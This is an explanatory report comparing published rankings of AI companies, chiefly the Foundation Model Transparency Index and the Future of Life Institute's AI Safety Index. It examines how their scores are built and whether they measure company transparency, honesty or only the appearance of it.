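# Published rankings of AI companies and their effects on honesty and transparency

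## The rankings, and what they mean by transparency and honesty

In a published ranking of AI companies, an outside group scores several developers by the same criteria and publishes the results side by side. Publishers call these rankings indexes, scorecards or report cards. Some cover how much a company discloses about its models, some cover how it handles the models' dangers, and some cover both. The oldest of the main rankings appeared in October 2023, so there are only a few years of evidence of their effects. The question is whether public rankings make AI companies more open and truthful, or only better at appearing that way.

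### Who publishes the rankings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) dates from 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the index and check each company against 100 indicators (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025). Each indicator is a question, such as what the model cost to build, and a company earns a point if it has disclosed an adequate answer. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged just under 41 points.

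The index is based at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Both have partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and state that they did not affect the results. They also disclose that one of them took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. IBM came first with 95 points, which could suggest favoritism, but Google has the same ties and scored 41, almost exactly the average. Anyone can read the reports behind all 13 scores in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

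The other large ranking is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and takes donations. It covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts volunteered to give the grades. Only one domain, information sharing, is specifically about disclosure. Another, existential safety, concerns preparation for AI that could escape human control, and FLI's own convictions matter here. A company that thinks such dangers are remote will think part of its grade is unfair. Mistral, the French developer that came last, seems to be in that position, because FLI complains that the company's leaders play down the risks of advanced AI and at times dismiss them.

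SaferAI, also a nonprofit, rates safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set danger level. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME on SaferAI's second study on 17 July 2025, the day it and an earlier edition of the FLI index came out. Together, the two studies found "unacceptable" risk management at the leading companies.

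AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it without funding or an organisation behind it. In May 2025 he announced a rebuilt scorecard in *AI Lab Watch*. The accompanying post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, is unusually frank about the scorecard's weakness. He does not "feel great about the numbers" and regards the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they are much better than nothing.

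Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is a progress report rather than a ranking. Google, IBM, Microsoft and other technology companies founded Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, in 2016. The report covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 documents, but it rates two groups, "practice leaders" and the rest of the field, rather than individual companies. The page gives two different ratings for the rest of the field's progress in sharing usage information, "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

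The table sets the five side by side. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the source for the first row.

| Ranking | Publisher | What it scores | Evidence | Edition | Top and bottom, or main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI | Stanford CRFM, with Berkeley, Princeton and MIT researchers | Disclosure, on 100 indicators | Reports written by 7 companies; researchers' reports on 6 others | December 2025 | IBM (95); Midjourney and xAI (14 each) |
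| FLI index | Future of Life Institute | Safety conduct and disclosure, on 37 indicators | Public material and a company survey | July 2026 | Anthropic (C+); Mistral (F) |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Risk management and safety frameworks | Companies' published frameworks | Second study, July 2025 | Leading companies' risk management "unacceptable" |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Actions that companies take on safety | Information on companies' actions, which one person gathers | Last updated September 2025 | Its author stresses the information over the scores |
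| Progress report | Partnership on AI | Four information-sharing practices | More than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports | 2026 | Names no top or bottom company |

As of early December 2026, the newest FMTI was the December 2025 edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) report in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still listed the summer edition of its index on its home page. The next edition may come out soon, since the index appears twice a year and last winter's edition came out in December.

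### Transparency, company honesty and model honesty

Transparency is how much relevant information a company makes public, whether or not it is flattering. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines it almost the same way in its section on the company rankings. A table earlier in that chapter gives a stricter definition, which also requires that authorised people can inspect a system and verify that its makers built and ran it as intended. A company can earn most FMTI points by publishing information, without such an inspection.

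Transparency also differs from openness, which Wan and colleagues define as public access to at least a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The two are only loosely related. In the 2025 index, the five developers with open weights averaged 50 points and the other eight about 35. But Writer, which keeps its weights closed, scored 72, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released their weights but disclosed rather little about how they made their models, scored 31, 32 and 26.

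Company honesty, by contrast, means that a company's statements match what it knows and does, and that it keeps its promises or openly says that it has changed them. A disclosure score reflects this only indirectly. For example, IBM and Writer were the only companies to reveal what their models cost to build, and IBM put one of its Granite models at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Outsiders find this figure very hard to estimate, which makes the disclosure valuable but also means that the point IBM earned for it depends on a self-reported number. Nothing suggests that the number is wrong, but an invented one might have earned the same point. It would count as verified only if someone outside IBM, with enough access to find it false, had confirmed it.

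So a company can publish a lot and still mislead. Twelve of the 13 companies in the FMTI publish results from tests of their models' capabilities. Two of them, AI21 Labs and IBM, also publish the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. No company discloses how much its training data overlap with the test questions, so accurate scores can lead readers to overestimate a model whose training data included the answers. Stein-Perlman argued more bluntly, in the title of a June 2025 post, that companies' evaluation reports "mostly don't support their claims".

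Carbon emissions are a simpler example. Meta reported that training its Llama 4 models caused 1,999 tons of emissions by a location-based count and zero tons by a market-based count, which takes account of its clean-energy purchases. It was the only American technology giant to disclose anything on the subject. A company that published only the zero would have made a true disclosure that misled most of its readers. Doing this deliberately is called transparency-washing, which means disclosing a lot of harmless information to look open while withholding what matters.

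In the opposite case, a company publishes little but says nothing false. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic says that the information is proprietary and that it keeps it private to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledges that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google does the same for 30. Google sometimes gives reasons, including the risk that disclosure would give away trade secrets or that attackers might tamper with training data. Such refusals rightly lower a transparency score, because the public learns nothing about the training data or the computing power, but they do not deceive anyone. It is harder to tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and the FMTI researchers score disclosures, not motives.

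The FLI index comes closer to assessing company honesty. In the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. That is the judgement of a campaigning organisation and its reviewers, though two of the three companies it criticises are among the three it ranks highest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger limits, and the institute wants Anthropic, its top-ranked company, to reverse that change.

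Under the definition above, a company that drops a pledge is being honest if it announces the change and gives its reasons, but not if it quietly lets the pledge lapse. This holds even if the change makes the world less safe. A safety grade can fall by the same amount in both cases, which is one reason not to read the FLI index as a measure of honesty.

Model honesty is a property of the product, and means that an AI model's statements match what the model has reason to believe. Stanford HAI covers truthfulness, a related property that also includes factual accuracy. It reports a benchmark on which 26 leading models invented information at rates between 22% and 94%. In tests of whether models can tell knowledge from belief, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and the models did badly when a false statement was presented as something the user believed. Results like these do not settle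 whether OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, is an honest company. A company can honestly publish an unreliable model's error rates at launch, or break its promises while making a model that rarely produces false statements.

Rankings of models and rankings of companies can give opposite results. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models did worst. In the FMTI, developers of open-weight models have a higher average score than developers of closed models. These results are compatible because the tracker measures behaviour and the FMTI measures disclosure, but a buyer who took either as a measure of overall trustworthiness would be mistaken.

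### Four steps from a ranking to a change in conduct

The publishers want to change companies as well as measure them. Wan and colleagues count their index among the "mechanisms used to shape AI companies". For a ranking to change a company, someone must first gather evidence and the evidence must be turned into a score. Someone who matters to the company must then react to the score, and the company must change what it does rather than what it says.

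The FMTI relies heavily on companies for its evidence. For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to write a transparency report, which collects a company's disclosures indicator by indicator. The researchers wrote reports on six more, and the other ten received no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this sort of transparency was unsuitable for a firm that sells mainly to other businesses. The third reason is hard to believe, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Declining may still be sensible for a company that expects a bad score, at least if the researchers don't then write a report on it themselves.

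Scores make the evidence usable, since few people will read 1,300 answers from 13 companies, but anyone can see that 95 is more than 14. However, a score can obscure how much each disclosure matters. In the FMTI, a point for publishing a log of changes to the model, which every company earned, counts as much as a point for revealing the overlap between training data and test questions, which no company earned.

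A reaction to a ranking has to come from people whose opinion can harm the company. Reputational pressure is the expected loss or gain of customers, staff, investors or political goodwill that follows from how a company is seen. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its index is meant to create this pressure, to offset competition that may reward profit over safety. Wan and colleagues have a similar audience in mind: policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors. Journalists are the easiest to reach. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July edition of the FLI index, including Anthropic's C+ and xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. A story like that reaches many people, but it does a company no harm until some customer, employee or legislator acts on it.

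The two large indexes differ in how far a company's statements count as a change in conduct. For a transparency index, they partly do. When Writer reveals how much it spent on its model, the publication is itself the improvement that the researchers wanted. The FLI index is mostly about conduct, and a company can easily publish a policy without changing what it does. Meta's written policy on whistleblowers, for example, gets reasonable marks for quality, yet the Future of Life Institute finds that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids people to criticise the company. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but its leadership can overrule the group, and the institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove that power. Either company could rewrite its policy quickly, but someone would have to look inside the company to find out whether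 an employee can now speak up or whether the advisory group can stop a launch.

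## How a transparency score is built from company documents

Wan and colleagues wrote the indicators for the 2025 FMTI between January and March, and outside reviewers and the project's advisory board commented on them in March and April. In late April the team invited companies to take part. The companies and the team prepared reports in May and June, and the team scored them over the summer. The companies could then respond before the results came out in December. All the evidence came from what the companies had written, either for the index or earlier, and the team did not inspect anyone's training data or computers.

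### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into building a model, such as training data, computing power and money; 30 concern the model itself; and 36 concern what happens after release. Each indicator has a question, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a good answer, and no partial credit is given.

Whether a company earns a point depends more on an indicator's notes than on its question. One indicator reads, "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" To earn the point, a company must give a figure to at least one significant digit, in a sensible unit such as tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. It must also separate text from images and audio, and count only the data it trained on. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM got the point for stating that it trained its Granite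 models on 12 trillion tokens. For the indicator on the subjects that the data cover, "internet data" is too vague to count. IBM got that point by listing percentages, starting with 40% for finance and business.

In other places the notes require less than the question suggests. One question is whether a company describes its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. The notes require the company to list the data that is public or available from third parties and say where to get it, but not to provide anything on data it developed itself. IBM earned this point although it stated that some of the data sets it curated are not public. An outsider could use IBM's list to rebuild a good part of the training data, but not all of it.

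A single fact can also earn several points. IBM reported that it had acquired no new human-generated data for the model and received three points: one for the sources of such data, one for the instructions to workers, and one for their pay and conditions. This is reasonable, since the statement covers all three topics, but a company that hired thousands of people to write and label data would have to disclose far more to earn the same three points.

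A company's score also depends on which model is assessed. The team scored each company on one flagship model as of May 2025, which participating companies chose in consultation with the researchers. Mistral's was Medium 3, whose weights are closed, so the models that Mistral releases openly did not raise its score. The team leaves out universities and nonprofits because their practices differ from those of for-profit companies.

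### Reports by companies and reports by researchers

In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the team approached wrote their own reports. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, or up to six with an extension, and could include information they had never published, which became public when the team later released the reports.

The researchers picked six more companies for their importance. Anthropic and xAI were at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek were leading Chinese developers, Midjourney represented image models and Mistral represented Europe. For these six, the researchers could use only public information, so they searched company websites, code repositories, technical papers, regulatory filings and model cards, which are short documents describing a model. A Chinese-speaking team member reviewed material that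 Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published in English.

Only official company sources count towards the score. The team excludes press reports because they might bias the results and the company may not have confirmed them. This rule keeps out rumours, but also outside evidence. News organisations have reported many deals by AI developers to license training material, yet IBM is the only one of the 13 companies that names its licensed sources. Press coverage may therefore contain more about a company's data deals than its transparency report does. If a press investigation contradicted a company's answer, the company would presumably keep its point.

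The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, and both are probably right. One is that companies know things that no search could find, such as how they organise their staff. Only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point on 59% of the indicators about inputs, compared with 17% of those about the model and 22% of those about its use. The other is that companies willing to write a report are more open to begin with. The team checked this on six indicators that depend on things anyone can see, such as open weights or published terms of use. Writing a report shouldn't help much on these, but the companies that wrote one still averaged 4.6 of the six points, against 3.5 for the others.

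The companies that wrote reports scored about 30% higher than the others on the publicly visible items and more than twice as high overall. This suggests that much of the gap comes from writing the report, though six indicators and 13 companies are limited evidence. The gap also depends heavily on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, since the other four companies that wrote reports average only 36.5 points. Anthropic wrote no report but discussed the researchers' draft with them at length, and it scored 46, higher than any of those four.

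The team also ran an AI agent for the six companies without reports of their own. The agent could search a company's sites up to ten times per indicator and read the PDF files it found. On average, it found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. It did best on material about a model's use, which companies tend to scatter over many pages. It found almost nothing new on inputs and missed more, probably because those answers are in a few long technical documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers had to check everything, and they alone decided the scores.

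The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, one of the six models under review. Despite this possible conflict of interest, it found extra material on 13 indicators for Anthropic, exactly its average. More importantly, if experienced human researchers overlook relevant material on 13 of 100 indicators, a company with badly organised documents may lose points for disclosures it has made.

### Scoring, and the exchange with the companies

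Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Before the companies responded, the average score was about 31, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.75, where 1 is perfect. That is good for judgements of this kind. But 138 disagreements come to more than ten per company, and some companies' scores are much closer than that, such as Google's 41, Amazon's 39 and OpenAI's 35. Discussion should have removed many of the errors, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a gap of two or three points is still very weak evidence that one company is more transparent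 than another.

The companies' responses changed the scores more. The team sent every company its provisional result, including the six that had not written reports, and gave each a week for a first reply. Many companies followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points, from about 31 to the final 40.69. This phase added about a quarter of the average final score. Nearly all of the increase came from the exchange with the scorers, and a little came from the team's efforts to apply its criteria consistently. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66.

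Whether these gains are a flaw depends on what the companies added. If a company points to a document that the scorers missed, its new score is more accurate. If it reveals something for the first time, the public gains information, which is the purpose of the index. But if it only rewords an answer to fit the scorers' notes, its score rises and nobody learns anything. Wan and colleagues report the total gain but not how much came from each kind of change. They acknowledge that companies that put more effort into the process score considerably higher, so scores partly measure willingness to work with the scorers.

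### Which topics companies disclose

The table gives the average share of points that companies earned on the main topics. It also shows how many indicators each topic has, and so how much that topic counts toward the total.

| Topic | Indicators | Average earned | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 5 | 15% | Eight companies earned nothing |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% | No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its model |
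| Computing power | 9 | 26% | IBM and Writer earned every point; no one else reached half |
| Impact | 7 | 29% | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned nothing |
| Acquisition of training data | 12 | 31% | Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned more than half |
| Risks | 5 | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch |
| Capabilities | 4 | 40% | Twelve companies published test results |
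| Monitoring after release | 7 | 43% | IBM earned every point; four companies earned none |
| Release | 8 | 69% | All published terms of use and a change log |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 69% | All stated which uses they permit and prohibit |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 5 | 75% | Seven companies earned every point |

Companies disclose least about inputs, where they averaged 9.2 of 34 points. Midjourney and Mistral earned none, while IBM earned all 34. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data, and competition, which makes computing power a trade secret. Companies are much more willing to publish documents they need anyway, such as terms of use, which help them defend themselves in court. The same reasoning explains why 12 companies publish tests of what their models can do but only four publish tests of risks at launch.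 Good capability results attract customers, while someone suing the company could use a published risk against it.

Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a matter of choice, since IBM and Writer disclose what others withhold. This is only partly convincing, because a company whose lead rests on its training methods has more to lose from describing them than IBM does. The makers of the models that probably took the most computing power to train also disclose the least about that computing power. Still, fear of competitors is a poor explanation for some of the missing points. Several companies, including Google and Meta, do not explain in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from the training data when the user asks for deletion.

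### What a point proves

A point means that a company has published an answer that satisfies the notes, not that the answer is true. IBM states that training Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66 × 10²³ computing operations, which it calculated from 832,102 hours of processor time. Outsiders can do a rough check using a common rule of thumb for language models: six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). With 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, that gives 5.76 × 10²³, close to IBM's figure. This agreement is some evidence that the figure is right, but all of these numbers come from IBM, and anyone inventing one could have made it fit the others. The scorers also accepted the figure although they were reviewing a later version of the model, Granite 3.3.

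IBM says that it acquired no new human-generated data, but it names Scale among the companies from which it licenses data. Stanford CRFM's own notes give Scale AI as an example of a supplier of new human-generated data. Both of IBM's answers can be true, because Scale may have supplied data it already had, but the scoring process does not require anyone to check. IBM also reports that Schellman, an outside audit firm, had access to its training data while certifying that the company meets ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. This earned IBM a point for outside access. Most companies report less scrutiny than this, but a certificate for management processes does not verify the number of tokens.

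A company can earn a point without disclosing the information. Since 2025, a developer that does not know how much energy its rented computers used gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that has the figure. The team also generally gives the point if the company makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure. IBM received full credit for its answer on payments for licensed data, though it said its contract with one supplier, Webhose, prevented it from giving details. For the indicator on the pay and protection of data workers, a company can earn the point by stating that it is not aware of the practices.

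The rule is well justified, because a company that admits what it doesn't know is being honest, and without the rule a small developer would lose points for its supplier's secrecy. But the rule makes the totals harder to interpret. Writer earned all five points for usage data, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Part of the reason is presumably that Writer, like IBM, said it lacks this information because its customers run the products. Readers who see 100% for usage data are likely to assume they can look up how people use Writer's model. The rule also gives companies no reason to demand better information from suppliers or to refuse a confidentiality clause.

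### The 2023 critique and the replies

The most detailed criticism of the method appeared in October 2023, within days of the first edition. Lambert and three co-authors argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, published a corrected version on its blog.

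The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a language model from a large research collaboration called BigScience, which had released it openly with extensive documentation of its data. Fortune (2023) reported that the model had scored 53 points, with zero for risks and mitigations. The critics rescored it at 87, and at 85 in the corrected version. All of them had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, a conflict of interest they disclosed.

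Part of the 32-point difference concerns matters of fact. EleutherAI says the scorers gave no credit for stating who owned the computers, although the BLOOM-Z paper states this, and overlooked data documentation linked from the model card. The critics also say the model's licence already covered the rules on use, which account for at least seven more points. They counted more than ten questions that make no sense for a research model anyone can download, such as how many people it affects. Hugging Face, which hosts BLOOM-Z, could hardly have answered that without monitoring its users.

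*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first edition, says the index team included BLOOM-Z because they wanted to assess Hugging Face as a company they could track over time. It acknowledges that Hugging Face had not built the model alone. The team let all ten companies contest their scores before publication, and eight did, so Hugging Face had a chance to point out missing documents. On the inapplicable questions, the team told the critics that a developer can earn points by stating that it does not store or sell user data. EleutherAI replied that researchers cannot be expected to disclaim in advance everything they might later be criticised for.

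The critics make the stronger case about BLOOM-Z, though their figure of 85 is probably too high. Some of the added points depend on treating a licence as equivalent to a company's usage policy, which is debatable. But the agent's results in 2025 show that researchers searching by hand do miss relevant documents, and many of the questions clearly suit a company selling a service better than a free research model. The problem has since become smaller, because from 2024 the team asked companies to write their own reports, and the 2025 edition covers only companies. With only companies in the ranking, readers can no longer compare commercial developers with a research project like BLOOM-Z.

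The critics' second complaint was about weighting. All indicators count equally, so a topic's share of the score depends on how many indicators cover it. By EleutherAI's count, releasing a model's weights and its training data was worth 3 points out of 100, even though many researchers regard these as the core of transparency. The index team answered that open weights help a developer earn points on six indicators. EleutherAI then found that OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are closed, had earned five of the six. GPT-4 scored 48, only five points less than BLOOM-Z, although OpenAI had publicly declined to describe the model's size, data or training method.

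The third complaint was that a checklist rewards paperwork. EleutherAI called the index "mostly pay-to-win", because a large company can hire people to write a document for every indicator, whether or not the documents are useful. Bommasani and colleagues had already listed this danger among the limitations of transparency. They had also pointed out that 82 of the 100 indicators were achievable, since at least one of the ten companies had earned the point for each. They meant to encourage companies, but the critics read this as instructions for gaming the index.

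The 2025 edition addresses much of this criticism. Only nine indicators are unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several others stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so saying that a language model can generate text might have been enough. Now the company has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. To earn a point for reproducible tests, it must publish the code and the prompts. The rule about suppliers addresses EleutherAI's objection that companies renting computers often cannot know their energy use. The team also reports how much scores rose in the response phase, information that critics had found missing in 2023. Lambert was one of three outside reviewers of the new indicators.

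The results also count against the idea that a company can buy a high score. The six established technology companies average 41 points and the seven start-ups 40, and without IBM the established companies would average 30. Google, Amazon and Meta could easily afford staff to fill in the form, but none of them scored more than 41. There is some evidence that IBM tailored its answers to the scoring, since almost all of them follow the format of the team's example answers. But that format required IBM to publish specific figures that most of its competitors keep secret, such as the cost of its model, and these are more useful than the paperwork the critics had in mind.

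Weighting every indicator equally is still open to objection. Google finished two points ahead of Amazon, having earned ten points that Amazon did not, while Amazon earned eight that Google did not. If three of Amazon's eight counted double, Amazon would be ahead. No set of weights would satisfy everyone, and equal weights are at least easy to understand. But they give a disclosure that outsiders can test the same credit as one they have to take on trust. When a company releases its model's weights, anyone can run the model and compare it with the company's description. In 2025 that release earned one point, the same as naming the company that supplies the computers.

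## How expert panels grade companies, and why rankings disagree

The Future of Life Institute sets no weights for the indicators within each domain of its AI Safety Index. Its expert reviewers decide for themselves which ones matter most. They can mark a company down heavily for one serious failing, which the FMTI's checklist does not allow, but nobody outside the panel can recalculate the result.

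### From evidence to grade

The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators across six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). The institute chose the nine companies mainly for the capability of their models, but its rules also require at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

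The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. They preferred companies' own documents, but unlike the FMTI team they also used news reports and outside tests of the models. In April they sent a 35-question survey, with nearly half the questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous survey.

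Staff then sorted the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain and sent the sheets to the seven reviewers: five professors, the director of an Oxford programme on AI governance, and the founder of a youth-led campaign group. Each sheet briefly defines the grades. For instance, a grade of B for governance requires defined roles and accountability measures with only minor gaps. Reviewers graded the domains they knew about, so not all seven graded every domain. The institute converted the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

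Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would count for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators for less than 2%. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which lowers every company's total.

The table gives the summer grades by domain, with the overall grades from the winter 2025 edition for comparison.

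| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
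| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not included | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### A downgrade of 0.03 points

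The Future of Life Institute gives each company the highest letter grade whose minimum score it reaches. C starts at 2.0 and C+ at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. OpenAI had scored 2.31, a C+, in the winter edition, which means that a fall of 0.03 points on a scale of more than four lowered its grade on the scorecard. Google DeepMind fell by 0.07 and kept its C. Axios reported a C for both companies, although OpenAI was 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind and 0.02 short of a C+. The institute's own report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C on the scorecard but as a C+ in the results chapter.

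If the Future of Life Institute rounded to the nearest letter grade instead of rounding down, OpenAI would have kept its C+, Anthropic would have a B- and xAI would have passed with a D-. OpenAI's score is also up from 2.10 a year earlier.

The net change was small, but OpenAI's grade fell in three domains, including from B to C+ for risk assessment, and rose in two. OpenAI may have changed, but the panel and the questions also changed. Two of the eight winter reviewers left and one new reviewer joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. If five people graded a domain and one of them gave OpenAI a C where a predecessor had given it a B, that alone would lower the overall score by 0.033, enough to account for the whole downgrade.

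Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can check whether something like this happened, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. In the summer 2025 edition, it said it does this to keep assessments candid. The concern is reasonable, since professors may depend on AI companies for funding, access to models or jobs for their students, and some would hesitate to fail a company under their own names.

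But a C could come from reviewers who all chose C or from a panel split between Bs and Ds, and readers should trust the second much less. The reviewers did disagree at times. On governance, some found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Unlike the FMTI team, the institute doesn't publish how often its reviewers agree.

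Confidentiality also makes trends hard to interpret. DeepSeek fell from C- to D- for information sharing, although the ten indicators in that domain stayed the same. Stricter reviewers are a plausible explanation, because DeepSeek disclosed little to begin with and seems to have had little it could withdraw in seven months. The institute could fix most of this by publishing the grades without names, or even just the highest and lowest grade in each domain.

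### The ten information-sharing indicators

The information-sharing domain covers quite different things from the FMTI. None of its indicators concerns training data, computing power or cost.

| Indicator | How the companies did |
|---|---|
| System prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model | Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs |
| Behaviour specification, a document on how the model should act | Anthropic and OpenAI publish one; Meta has promised one |
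| Report to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI submitted one; the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta declined |
| Seoul safety commitments of 2024 | All but Alibaba and DeepSeek signed; Mistral and Z.ai have not published the safety frameworks they promised |
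| FLI's own survey | Five of the nine answered |
| October 2025 statement on superintelligence | Z.ai's chief executive signed; no other company's leaders did |
| Reporting of serious incidents to governments | Anthropic describes a procedure; OpenAI says it has no written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Leaders' openness about extreme risks | Anthropic's leaders have been among the most outspoken; Mistral's play the risks down |
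| Engagement with AI safety legislation | Reviewers found Anthropic generally positive, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI more hostile |

Two of the ten indicators depend on a company's dealings with the institute. The survey is the easier one to defend because the institute publishes the answers in full, so a company that responds may tell the public things it has published nowhere else, such as how it handles complaints from staff. But the institute's staff also copy the answers into the grading sheets for other indicators, so a helpful answer can count twice. A company that published the same information on its own website would get no credit for the survey. Some companies may also be wary of helping an organisation that campaigns for restrictions on their work.

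Counting an endorsement of the superintelligence statement as information sharing is harder to justify. The institute organised the statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A signature is a public position that others can hold a company to, and many people would like to know where the leaders of AI companies stand. But people learn nothing from it about the company's models or practices, and a chief executive who thinks a ban is a mistake and says so is more honest than one who signs to get a better grade.

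If the ten indicators had equal weight, going from an F to an A on either the survey or the statement would add 0.07 to a company's overall score. Doing so on both would add 0.13, about four times OpenAI's change from winter to summer. But the reviewers seem to have given these two indicators little weight. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, yet it got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba, which did neither.

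### Grades that take companies at their word

The institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Anthropic's C+, like every other grade, is therefore what the reviewers thought the company's practices deserved if it describes them accurately.

The assumption matters more in some domains than in others. Grades for current harms depend partly on outside tests and news reports, and governance grades depend partly on press coverage of how companies treat dissenting staff. For risk assessment, most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts of their tests. The grading sheets also record, based on Anthropic's answer to the survey, that the company has put most of its safety framework into practice.

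The main effect of assuming that companies answer truthfully is to give them an incentive to lie. OpenAI said it has no written requirement to report incidents to outsiders, and reviewers were free to mark it down for that. A company that falsely claimed to have such a requirement would probably have got a better grade, unless an employee or a journalist exposed the lie.

### How SaferAI scores safety frameworks

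SaferAI grades one document from each company, its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack. Every company scored below 25% on defining such limits.

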